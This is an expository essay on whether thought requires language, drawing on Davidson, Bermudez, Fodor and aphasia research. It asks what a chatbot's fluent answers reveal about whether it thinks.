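# Thought, Language and the Intelligence of Chatbots

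## How language came to stand for thought

Philosophers have long studied the relation between language and thought, and linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists have taken it up more recently. The main dispute is whether people need words to reason, plan and solve new problems, or use words only to communicate what they have already worked out. The answer had little practical importance before chatbots, because nearly everything that spoke in full sentences was human. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, so their users have to decide what a fluent answer shows about the program that produced it.

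They approach that decision with a habit they developed by judging people. *The Sound of Intellect*, a study of how recruiters judge job candidates, points out that nobody can observe another person's intellect directly, so people infer it from outward signs. Speech is among the most informative of these. Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, describes an experiment by the psychologist Christoph Heine and colleagues in which 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos of strangers whose intelligence the researchers had already tested. The strangers did tasks such as reading a weather report aloud or explaining what "symmetry" means, and the viewers rated how intelligent each one was. Some viewers were much more accurate than others. The accurate ones relied on how clearly a stranger articulated words and on the vocabulary and content of what the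 stranger said. Speech evidently gives some indication of a person's intelligence, though most of the viewers were university students, many of them studying psychology, and other people may judge less accurately.

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain symmetry and get a clear, well-worded answer. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, note that people use the statements of others as "a window into their minds". Thinkers from René Descartes to Alan Turing went further and treated conversation as the test a machine would have to pass. Whether a chatbot's statements reveal a mind in the same way depends on how language and thought are related, and people use both words loosely in everyday speech.

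### Language, speech, communication and thought

Language is a shared system of words and grammar that maps forms to meanings. The forms can be sounds, written marks or movements of the hands and face, so speech is only one kind of language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, distinguish language from speech in the same way, and blame some of the confusion in brain research on scientists who treated the two as the same.

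American Sign Language is a full language that uses no sound. The NIDCD, the US government's research institute for deafness and communication disorders, describes it as complete and natural, with a grammar that differs from that of English. To ask a question, a signer raises the eyebrows, widens the eyes and tilts the body forward, where an English speaker might raise the pitch of the voice and change the word order. According to *Iconicity and Sign Lexical Acquisition*, a review of research on how people learn signs, each sign combines a handshape, an orientation, a location and a movement. Changing any one of these makes a different sign, much as changing the first sound of "mat" makes "bat".

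Communication is a much wider category than language, and includes any signal one creature uses to inform or influence another. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) describes experiments in which researchers played recordings of these calls when no predator was near. The monkeys ran into trees when they heard the leopard call, looked up when they heard the eagle call and looked down when they heard the snake call. So monkeys can tell the kind of danger from the call alone. But a few fixed calls, with no grammar for combining them into new messages, are not a language.

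Complex thought is reasoning, planning, inference or abstraction that goes beyond perception and habit, such as working out a cause or solving a new problem. Recognising a face or driving home by the usual road does not qualify. A New Caledonian crow called Betty is a well-known candidate for complex thought in another species. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002), in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, put a straight piece of garden wire on top of a vertical tube with a small bucket of food inside. In nine of ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up, although she had hardly ever handled anything pliable. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of the same skill in cockatoos, cites experiments in which human children failed at the same task up to the age of five, and most succeeded only at eight.

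Betty's case later became less clear. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, reported that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows bent their stick tools while making them, and that one of the techniques matched Betty's. Betty was caught in the wild as a young bird, so she may have been following a routine that her species already has. Rutz and colleagues think the rook is a better example, because it has bent wire into hooks in captivity but has never been seen using tools to forage in the wild. The disagreement is over the "beyond habit" part of the definition of complex thought. Both sides assume that crows have no language, and still treat whether Betty worked something out as a question that experiments can settle.

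### Three claims about how they are related

People who argue about language and thought often slide between three different claims:

- The necessity claim: complex thought, or some kind of it, is impossible without language.
- The sufficiency claim: whatever has full command of language also has complex thought.
- The evidence claim: competent language use is good evidence of thought, though neither guarantees the other.

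The claim that thought requires language has stronger and weaker versions. Fedorenko and colleagues sort them by how much of thought they cover, by whether language makes thinking possible or only faster and more accurate, by which features of language matter, and by whether the mind needs language throughout life or only while it develops. They argue, largely from evidence about the brain, that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language transforms human thinking and may be the key to more general artificial intelligence, but they add that the medium of thinking need not be linguistic. Someone can therefore give language a very large role in thought without accepting the strongest version of the necessity claim.

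The claim that language is necessary for thought is easy to confuse with the claim that it is sufficient, because both tie language to thought, but neither follows from the other. A creature that thinks without language would refute only the necessity claim, since the sufficiency claim concerns things that have language, while a fluent talker that does not think would refute only the sufficiency claim. Even if complex thought requires language, a machine might have all the language it needs and lack something else that thought requires, just as a car with a full tank will not move without an engine. A person can thus consistently believe that nobody thinks without words and that chatbots, which have plenty of words, do not think. It is equally consistent to hold that language always brings thought and that crows and infants do some thinking without it.

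The sufficiency claim, that full command of language guarantees thought, also implies that anything that thinks badly must have a poor command of language, which its supporters may not want to accept. Mahowald and colleagues point to critics who reason this way, taking a model's lapses in common sense as proof that it is a bad model of language.

Whether the sufficiency claim can be tested depends on what "command of language" includes. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning and social understanding by definition. If "full command" means both kinds together, the sufficiency claim is true but nearly trivial, because the definition already includes thinking. The claim can be tested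 only if command of language means formal competence, or at least some skill that an observer can recognise without first deciding whether the speaker thinks.

The evidence claim can survive the failure of both the others. Some people drive well without a licence, and some licence holders can no longer drive, so a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to drive. A car-hire firm that asks to see one is still being sensible. Probability theory gives the reason in one line:

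$$\frac{P(\text{thinks}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{does not think}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{thinks})}{P(\text{does not think})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{thinks})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{does not think})}$$

The left side gives the odds that something thinks after an observer has found it fluent. On the right, the first fraction gives the odds before that finding, and the last fraction measures how much the fluency should change them. If the necessity claim were true of all complex thought, and every thinker were fluent, the top of the last fraction would equal one. If the sufficiency claim were true, and fluency amounted to full command of language, the bottom would be zero and fluency would be proof of thought. The evidence claim requires only that the top be much larger than the bottom. For example, if 90 per cent of thinking things and 1 per cent of unthinking things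 were fluent, the necessity and sufficiency claims would both be false, but fluency would still multiply the odds of thought by 90.

But the bottom of that fraction can change while the top stays the same. If 90 per cent of unthinking things became fluent too, the multiplier would fall to one, and an observer could learn nothing from fluency about whether something thinks.

Something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models were widely used, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by 26 dollars, on a site where bids ran from 30 to 250 dollars. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort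 were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would do so.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes the letter at a click. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell the difference, and employers began to give more weight to a worker's record on the site. Every applicant in these studies was a person and could presumably think, so the results concern skill at a job, not whether someone has a mind. But they show that writing can lose its value as evidence without getting worse. Whether conversation has lost its value as evidence of thought in the same way depends partly on what chatbots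 are.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is built on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The pieces of text, called tokens, are often words or parts of words. During this first stage, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text, usually from the web, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

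Lupyan and colleagues observe that a network needs only simple statistics to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". Predicting the last line of a proof or the next move in a chess commentary is harder, and how a network does it is disputed.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well respond to a question by adding three more, as if it were completing an exam paper. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust its weights to make the kinds of answers people prefer more probable. Lupyan and colleagues describe the supervised part of this training, which uses the examples, as relatively small, and add that it works only on a network that has already learned a great deal from prediction.

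Reasoning models go through another stage of training that uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward. Developers give the model problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, each time writing out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the attempts that ended in a correct answer more probable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists reinforcement learning alongside pretraining among the lines of work behind the model. This stage changes the target of training from matching what people wrote to reaching the right answer, even if no person ever wrote the steps that led there.

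Developers now train these systems on program code and images as well as prose. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a technical account of one of its 2026 models, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data among the training data. The systems are still called language models, but an argument about what a machine could learn from words alone does not automatically apply to them.

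### Two ways to be wrong

People who talk with a chatbot can make two opposite mistakes. One is to credit it with thought that it does not have. Mahowald and colleagues regard it as an old fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. People attributed intelligence and intentions even to Eliza, a very basic dialogue program of the 1960s. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a well-phrased answer to a question the program cannot work out.

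The other mistake is to deny thought that is there, and people do this to one another. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter* (2017), Amick, Chang and colleagues played recordings of eight adults who stutter and eight who do not, all reading from the same set of school passages. The listeners, two groups of ten students, knew nothing about the speakers, and the stuttering was slight. They still rated the speakers who stutter as less intelligent. The study is small, but the listeners were clearly mistaken, because stuttering is a disorder of the motor control of speech and the speakers had not chosen their own words. With machines, the temptation to deny thought usually comes from knowing how developers built them. A person who has learned that a chatbot began as a predictor of text may decide that no answer it gives could count as reasoning, and may then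 be unprepared for what it can do.

Both mistakes are harder to catch in a chatbot than in a person. Someone with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still show thought in other ways, such as composing music. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on how researchers test such systems, points out that a language model has no separate way to show thought. A text-based test of its thinking also tests its language, so a good or bad score could come from either.

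## Philosophical arguments that thought requires language

Many philosophers, from the rationalists to the American pragmatists, have believed that thought requires language, but few argued for it in any detail. The American philosopher Donald Davidson noticed this and tried to give a detailed argument, first in *Thought and Talk* (1975). Many readers found that essay unconvincing, so he argued differently in *Rational Animals* (1982), later reprinted in his collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). By then he had given at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think".

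Davidson believes that a creature cannot have any thoughts unless it has language, which for him means that it can express many thoughts and, above all, interpret the speech of others. He does not believe that every thought needs a matching sentence, or that thinking is silent talking. The thoughts he has in mind are propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing whose content a speaker can give in a clause, as in "she believes that the shop is shut". A creature without them could still tell colours apart, learn, and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones. But it would have no complex thought, because reasoning and planning work on beliefs and desires.

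### Malcolm's dog

Davidson tests the claim on an example from another philosopher, Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up at the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

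Davidson first asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, because she may not know that these are the same tree. Whether a belief report is true can therefore depend on how it describes things, a feature philosophers call semantic opacity. An observer can find out which descriptions a person accepts, but it is hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree.

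Davidson argues that the problem remains even if we say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. The dog must still pick out the tree in some way, and he doubts that it can think of anything as a tree. A creature that has the concept of a tree also has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. The dog need not have any particular one of these beliefs, but if it has none of them, an observer has no reason to say that its belief is about a tree.

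These points do not show that the dog has no beliefs. It may sort the world into kinds that English words don't match well, such as tall things that cats vanish up, and it could have a belief that an observer has trouble naming. Davidson concludes from these points only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". He also accepts that people have no better general way of explaining what animals do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He replies that someone who knows no engineering could explain a heat-seeking missile the same way, by saying that it wants to destroy a plane, and would be wrong. But he concedes that animals behave much more like people than missiles do. To show that the dog has no beliefs, he has to find something that belief requires and only language can provide.

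### From error to language

Davidson thinks he has found it in the idea of being wrong. His main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must grasp that what it believes could be false.
2. To grasp that, it must have the concept of a belief, a state that can be true or false.
3. A creature can have that concept only if it communicates in language with others, who interpret it and whom it interprets.
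4. So only creatures with language have beliefs. All the other propositional attitudes depend on beliefs, so only creatures with language have thoughts.

He supports the first two premises with an example about surprise. In it, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. A noise could startle a creature with no beliefs, but he argues that surprise requires more than having one belief and then another. He has to notice the contrast between his earlier belief and his current one, and that is a belief about a belief. Noticing this also involves the idea of an objective world, because whether the coin was there never depended on what he thought.

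The philosopher Donald Weiss offered a case of a creature that seems to reflect without language. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone. One day he heats a piece of metal, tries to hammer it flat and fails. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has thought about his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has reflective thoughts if he is surprised, but complains that Weiss takes the answer for granted in his description. This makes it hard to see what a creature without language could do to satisfy Davidson, since he can redescribe any apparent surprise as a complicated change in behaviour.

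Davidson bases his argument for the third premise on what communication requires. Two people who understand each other must be able to think about the same things, and each must assume that they share a world that either could be wrong about. So anyone who communicates in language has the idea of a truth that does not depend on one person's opinion. Davidson also needs the claim that only communication in language could provide this idea, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

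Davidson offers an analogy with triangulation instead. An observer can tell the direction of a distant object from one spot, but needs bearings from two places to work out how far away it is. Davidson suggests that two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other similarly form a triangle, with language as its base line. This gives each of them the idea of how things are, as opposed to how they seem.

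The people at the window know that the dog is wrong because they can compare its view of the cat with their own. If the cat now miaows from the maple and the dog races across, the dog has changed its behaviour. But on Davidson's account, it has never taken itself to have been mistaken, so it never had a belief about the oak.

### Whether the premises hold

Most critics reject the first premise, and the dog example shows why. The dog first acted as if the cat were in the oak and then as if it were in the maple. To make that change, it had to keep track of the cat but not of its own mind. A creature could therefore hold a belief and correct it without having the concept of a belief, much as a child can use nouns correctly without knowing what a noun is.

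Davidson's own example of the coin illustrates the same point. He says that believing there is a coin in his pocket and then ceasing to believe it is not enough for surprise. But someone who does only that has already given up a false belief, so the argument needs a reason why a creature could not correct all its beliefs this way. Davidson's reason is that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without sometimes being surprised about whether they were correct. He asserts this more than he argues for it. Anyone who believes something could plausibly change their mind, but it does not follow that they would have to notice the change.

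A defender of Davidson can still ask why the dog's state counts as a belief, since a missile also corrects its course. One answer is that a belief can serve many purposes. A dog that takes the cat to be up the oak might bark, wait underneath or give up and go home, depending on what else it wants, while the missile can only steer. This difference is one of degree and does not require the dog to think about its own beliefs.

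Another problem is the meaning of "concept of belief". Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. If the phrase means a full understanding that minds represent the world and can get it wrong, it is quite plausible that language helps a creature to acquire the concept, but much less plausible that every believer has it. Three-year-olds usually fail the standard test of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief, and hardly anyone concludes that these children have no beliefs. If the phrase means only some sensitivity to things not being as expected, every believer may well have the concept, but there is no obvious reason why it should require language.

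The third premise depends heavily on triangulation. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds that triangulation helps only minimally to explain how thoughts and words come to have objective content, which is what Davidson wants it to explain. The analogy is also awkward because, in Davidson's version, the observer who is free to move measures the distance alone. A single animal can likewise look at a thing from two sides, or see it and then smell it, and find that the two perceptions conflict. Davidson would say that this only changes what the animal does next, and does not give it the idea that it was wrong. But then it is unclear why adding a second animal would give it that idea, unless the two already understood each other as having views that could be wrong.

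Davidson put the word "argument" in quotation marks when he applied it to his own reasoning, and he later wrote that his considerations were nothing like a proof. They make it plausible that language and the idea of truth are closely connected in people, but they do not show that a creature without language has no beliefs.

### Thinking about one's own thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez defends a narrower claim in his book *Thinking without Words* (2003), that creatures without language cannot think about thoughts. He accepts that infants and some animals can think in a limited way, although Peter Carruthers notes in a review that Bermúdez grants animals at best a "proto-rationality" quite unlike the human kind. On his view, Malcolm's dog could think that the cat was up the oak, but it could not consider whether the scent on the trunk was good evidence for that. Bermúdez also argues that using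 the concept "not" means thinking about whether a thought is true, so creatures without language can have only simpler substitutes for proper logical concepts.

*Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) sets out Bermúdez's argument in nine steps that work by elimination. To evaluate a thought consciously, a person has to hold it in mind in a form that is like either language or a picture. That form must also reveal the parts of the thought and how they fit together. Pictures do not reveal this. Sentences in an unconscious mental code might, but nobody is aware of them. That leaves sentences of a natural language, which people usually hold in mind as inner speech, or silent talk to oneself.

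Bernués and Jorba think experiments count against this. Langenhoff and colleagues (2024) taught children aged four to six an invented category of toy, "blickets", and asked them how sure they were of their choices. The children became less sure when someone they took for an expert disagreed with them. They were apparently judging their own beliefs, though most were younger than six or seven, the age at which psychologists usually say inner speech begins. Evans and Brooks (1981) had adults judge whether conclusions followed logically while repeating a counting sequence, which is meant to occupy inner speech. These adults did no worse than those who were free to talk to themselves, and they answered faster. Forgeot d'Arc and a co-author (2011) had adults choose endings for silent cartoons while repeating words they heard through headphones. The repetition made them do worse overall, but they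 could still work out what the characters believed.

These results are evidence against the idea that people need to run sentences through their heads whenever they think about a thought. They are weaker evidence about creatures that have never had a language, because all the participants could speak. Learning a language might give people an ability that they can later use without words. The children could also have talked aloud to themselves, as Bernués and Jorba acknowledge.

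Lurz's *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007) raises a more basic objection, that Bermúdez may be confusing thoughts with the things that carry them. A person can wonder whether a piece of news is true without picturing the newspaper that printed it, and Bermúdez needs a further argument to show that nobody can wonder about a thought without having its sentence in mind.

Bernués and Jorba add a dilemma about inner speech, which often consists of a single word, such as "supermarket", in place of "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes". Bermúdez accepts that unconscious processes determine what such words mean. If they do, one word should reveal a thought as well as a whole sentence would, so the sentence is unnecessary. If whole sentences are needed, it is unclear how complete they have to be, because the logical structure of a thought can be unclear even in an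 ordinary sentence. In the extreme case, people would have to talk to themselves in the notation of formal logic, which almost nobody does.

### Fodor's inner code

Bermúdez dismisses unconscious mental sentences because people cannot introspect them. In a 2003 review of Bermúdez's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that introspection has turned out to be a poor guide to how minds work. He also asked why, if thoughts about thoughts need sentences, these should be sentences of a public language.

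Fodor had defended the alternative since *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, the code has words that combine into sentences, and a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they are combined. Someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale has a mental sentence for each belief, and can derive from them a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. Nobody speaks Mentalese or uses it to communicate, so it is not a language in the ordinary sense. Fodor therefore rejects the claim that thought requires such a language, although his theory makes thought resemble one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the theory is compatible with reasoning in creatures without language.

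Part of Fodor's case is that reasoning needs symbols to express its premises and conclusions. A picture can show rain, but it cannot express the thought that it is not raining, or that rain would spoil the picnic. Also, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if both thoughts are built from the same parts. This supports the idea that people think in a code whose parts can be rearranged, but English has such parts too, so Fodor needs another argument to show that the code is independent of English.

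Fodor's argument is about how children learn their first language. He thinks that they learn what a word means by forming a guess, for instance that "cat" applies to cats, and checking it against what people say. A child cannot form that guess without already being able to represent cats, and since it has no English word for them yet, it must represent them in some other system. An inner code therefore has to be in place before anyone learns a first language.

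The argument seems to lead to a regress, because the child would then need a third system to learn the inner code. Fodor answers that the code is innate. By this he means only that it is unlearned, so his view does not imply that anyone is born using a concept such as "carburettor". He agrees that people need the right experiences before they can think about carburettors. A similar regress could arise if people have to understand their mental sentences as they understand English ones. Defenders of the theory reply that people think in Mentalese without interpreting it.

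This argument assumes that children learn meanings by testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that they can build new concepts out of old ones by analogy and other methods, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that artificial neural networks show how a system could learn concepts without hypotheses. Davidson also describes the first steps differently. In his account, adults reward a small child for making a sound they find appropriate, and the child comes to associate the sound with a thing. The child grasps only later that what someone says can be true or false. Davidson still has to explain how associations turn into thoughts, and he admits that we lack even the vocabulary to describe the stages in between.

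Gauker (2026), a former student of Davidson's, takes a position between the two, arguing that basic communication in language can rest on thinking in images. If so, some thinking could come before language without an inner code of sentences. But anyone who extended this view to all thought would have to explain how images express "not" and "if".

Fodor's argument is strongest against the idea that a child needs no prior mental abilities to learn its first words. To learn "cat", a child must at least be able to tell cats from other things, and Davidson would agree. The argument is weaker as proof of a mental language, because a child may not need anything like a sentence in its mind to tell cats from dogs.

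### What this would mean for chatbots

If Davidson were right, a chatbot might be a better candidate for thought than Malcolm's dog, because it at least seems to have the language that thought requires. But even if thought requires language, having language may not be enough for thought. Davidson also sets a high standard for having language, and he denies that text alone can show that a machine meets it.

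Davidson makes this case in *Turing's Test* (1990), an essay on the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. In Davidson's simpler version, an interrogator reads the typed answers of a single hidden machine and has to decide whether it is thinking. If its English is perfect and its answers show knowledge of the world, Davidson accepts that this is no accident and that there must be thought behind the answers. But the thought could be the programmer's. The programmer may have known which words stand for which things, and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then have a meaning, but the machine would not mean anything by them. An interrogator who sees only text cannot rule this out.

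Davidson therefore wants the interrogator to be able to see the machine and check whether its words follow events that both can observe. Even this might not settle the matter, because someone could build a computer with sensors that responds "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, though it has never learned anything about dogs. Davidson compares it with a person who has met only "cogs", imaginary animals that look exactly like dogs, and who calls them "dogs". When that person calls a real dog a "dog", he does not mean what other people mean by the word. What a speaker means depends on the speaker's past as well as on present behaviour, although Davidson admits that it is unclear what kind of past is necessary.

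None of this rules out thinking machines. Davidson writes that if a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still count the friend as a person. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, thinks even the demand for a history is too strong. Kuczynski agrees that some thoughts require causal contact with the things they are about, but denies that rationality requires such contact. Arithmetic seems to support this objection, since nobody has causal contact with numbers.

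Today's chatbots only partly fit Davidson's examples. They learned the connections between words in training, rather than having a programmer write them down. Much of their training text came from people who had seen dogs, so a causal chain runs from real dogs to a chatbot's use of "dog". This chain might satisfy Davidson's requirement that a thought about squid or stars trace back somehow to real ones. But he also requires that an artefact has itself learned from causal interactions with the world, and it is doubtful whether training on text alone would count. A model that also takes in images, or acts through a robot, comes closer to meeting this requirement, and an observer can check whether its words match what both of them can see.

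Davidson does not think that people need to check one another in this way. A listener already knows roughly how human beings learn their words, so a little conversation reveals a great deal about a person's past. A listener cannot infer an artefact's past from how it talks, so Davidson advises watching it long enough to see some of that history happen.

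## People and animals that reason without language

If complex thought requires language, people who lose their language should also lose the ability to reason, and creatures that never had a language should not reason at all. Psychologists can test both predictions, and a single clear exception would refute the strongest version of this claim. Most of the possible exceptions are people with aphasia. It is hard to establish how much language they have lost, since someone who cannot speak may still understand a good deal.

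### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

One of the best-known candidates for a person who reasons without language is S.A., a retired police officer with severe damage to the language areas on the left side of his brain. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal published a study of him in 2000, which *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes in detail. S.A. could not form a sentence in speech or writing, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, match sentences to pictures or identify the meanings of verbs.

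Varley and Siegal gave S.A. tests that he could answer by pointing or by moving cards. One card showed a car that had crashed into a tree, and he had to point to the likely cause among pictures of an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. In another test, he arranged drawings into a story, such as the stages of building a house. He scored at the 84th percentile for adults.

They also tested his theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. They showed S.A. a container with something unexpected in it, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked him what another person would think was inside and what was really inside. To convey these questions, they had taught him that a flash card showing a thought bubble stood for guesses and a different card stood for facts. S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance.

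Adams describes similar results from two other people with severe aphasia. M.R. could not tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but answered all five questions about beliefs correctly and scored at the 64th percentile on the picture stories. S.T. played a silent game in which one player shows another where to put a token, only by moving their own token. S.T. succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in either role.

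Arithmetic allows a closer comparison with grammar. Swapping the nouns in "the man killed the lion" changes who died, and swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer from 46 to −46. In both cases a person has to notice each part's role, not only which parts are there. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (*Agrammatic but numerate*, 2005) used this parallel to test S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia, S.O. and P.R. For each sentence, the men chose between two pictures of the same event, one with the roles reversed, so guessing would score about 50 out of 100. They did the arithmetic in digits, with pencil and paper.

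| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (out of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (out of 100) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket problems resemble sentences that contain other sentences. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers on these problems came from ignoring the brackets. The men could also apply a rule repeatedly. When the researchers asked for a number between two whole numbers, then for bigger and bigger ones still below the upper limit, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and kept going.

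The men were probably not doing the sums silently in words. S.O. could write the correct number word for only 14 per cent of the quantities he saw, but he wrote the correct digits every time. S.A. also had trouble with number words. Varley and colleagues did not compare the men with healthy adults, so the scores do not show that the men's arithmetic was completely normal. But each man failed the sentences and solved most of the sums, a pattern called a dissociation, in which a person has lost one ability and kept another.

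Varley and colleagues suggest two explanations. The adult brain may have separate mechanisms for the structure of sentences and the structure of sums. Or it may have a single mechanism for both, which still works in these men but is cut off from their language. Even if the second explanation is right, people don't have to translate a sum into a sentence to solve it.

### Objections to the single cases

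Adams thinks that on the whole this evidence supports Fodor's view that people think in an inner code, but he raises several doubts about it. Varley's team tested fewer than ten people, whose injuries may have differed in ways that matter. Adams replies that a small number is less of a problem here than usual, because one white raven is enough to show that not all ravens are black. The patients' brains may also have reorganised after the injury, but scans taken while patients did calculations showed no sign of this on a large scale.

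Adams is more worried about the instructions. The patients must have understood what the researchers wanted, and they might have used some remaining language to do so. Varley told him that the researchers needed gestures, drawings and other informal means to explain the tasks. Adams takes this as a sign that the patients' language was inadequate for this, but he accepts that they could still have represented the task to themselves in words once they understood it.

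The men had lost grammar but still understood some words. S.A., S.O. and P.R. each matched at least 57 of 66 words to the right pictures, whether they heard or read them. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that arithmetic or reasoning about causes requires sentences, but weaker evidence about reasoning with no language at all.

An older experiment comes closer to that. In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack studied seven people with global aphasia, which severely impairs both speaking and understanding language. By Adams's account, they did little better than 50 per cent when matching words to pictures. But they could sort pictures into animals and plants, or into plants that people can and cannot eat. Over about a month, they also learned to use paper cut-outs as symbols for "same" and "different", and then applied them to new objects. Five of the seven learned a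 symbol for "not". These are abstract ideas, and some philosophers doubt that a creature without language could have a proper concept of "not". However, the patients showed their grasp of these ideas by using a system of symbols that was itself a little like a language.

### Aphasia and problem-solving in larger groups

Researchers are likely to write up the patients who surprise them, so larger groups are worth studying too. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) analysed records of 60 people who had had a single stroke on the left side of the brain. The 37 with aphasia averaged 35 per cent of the points on the picture-story test, against 61 per cent for the 23 without it. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces, which takes careful looking but little reasoning.

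Baldo and colleagues also analysed the scores of 81 stroke patients on a card-sorting test. The cards show shapes that vary in number, kind and colour. After each move, the examiner says "correct" or "incorrect", and the patient has to work out the sorting rule from this feedback. The examiner changes the rule from time to time without telling the patient. Patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 sorts on average, and the others completed 4.4. Patients who understood speech better tended to score higher. None of the seven people with the kinds of aphasia that most impair comprehension completed more than one sort.

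Baldo and colleagues think that people solve such problems partly by talking to themselves. If so, someone who has lost grammar but kept many words may still have useful inner speech, which could explain Varley's results. In their own records, too, people who had lost mainly grammar often reasoned well, so Baldo and colleagues agree with Varley that reasoning does not depend on grammar. They think a fair test would need people who can neither understand language nor produce it meaningfully, but they say it would be impossible to explain a theory-of-mind task to their most severely affected patients.

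They also suggest that the two groups of researchers used different kinds of tests. Working out what someone believes may take less planning and self-monitoring than sorting cards by a changing rule. In 2006, Apperly and colleagues studied a man with severe aphasia who passed the belief tests but did very badly at card sorting. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because S.A. scored at the 84th percentile on the same picture-story test on which Baldo's patients did poorly.

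A correlation between aphasia and poor reasoning could also arise if one injury caused both. Fedorenko and colleagues expect this to be common, because brain areas that support reasoning lie close to the language areas. They add that a small injury to the language areas does not usually cause severe or lasting aphasia, since different parts of those areas do similar work. People with severe aphasia therefore tend to have large injuries, which are more likely to affect other brain areas too. In Baldo's group of 60, damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others.

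Baldo and colleagues adjusted their statistics for the amount of damage, but injuries of the same size can be in different places. They acknowledge that separate networks for language and reasoning might overlap in the brain. Results from their comparison test also make it less clear that reasoning in particular suffered. In this test, which involves less reasoning, patients point out what is missing from a drawing. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But by the published norms for their age, 19 per cent of the people with aphasia were impaired at this test and only 14 per cent at arranging the stories.

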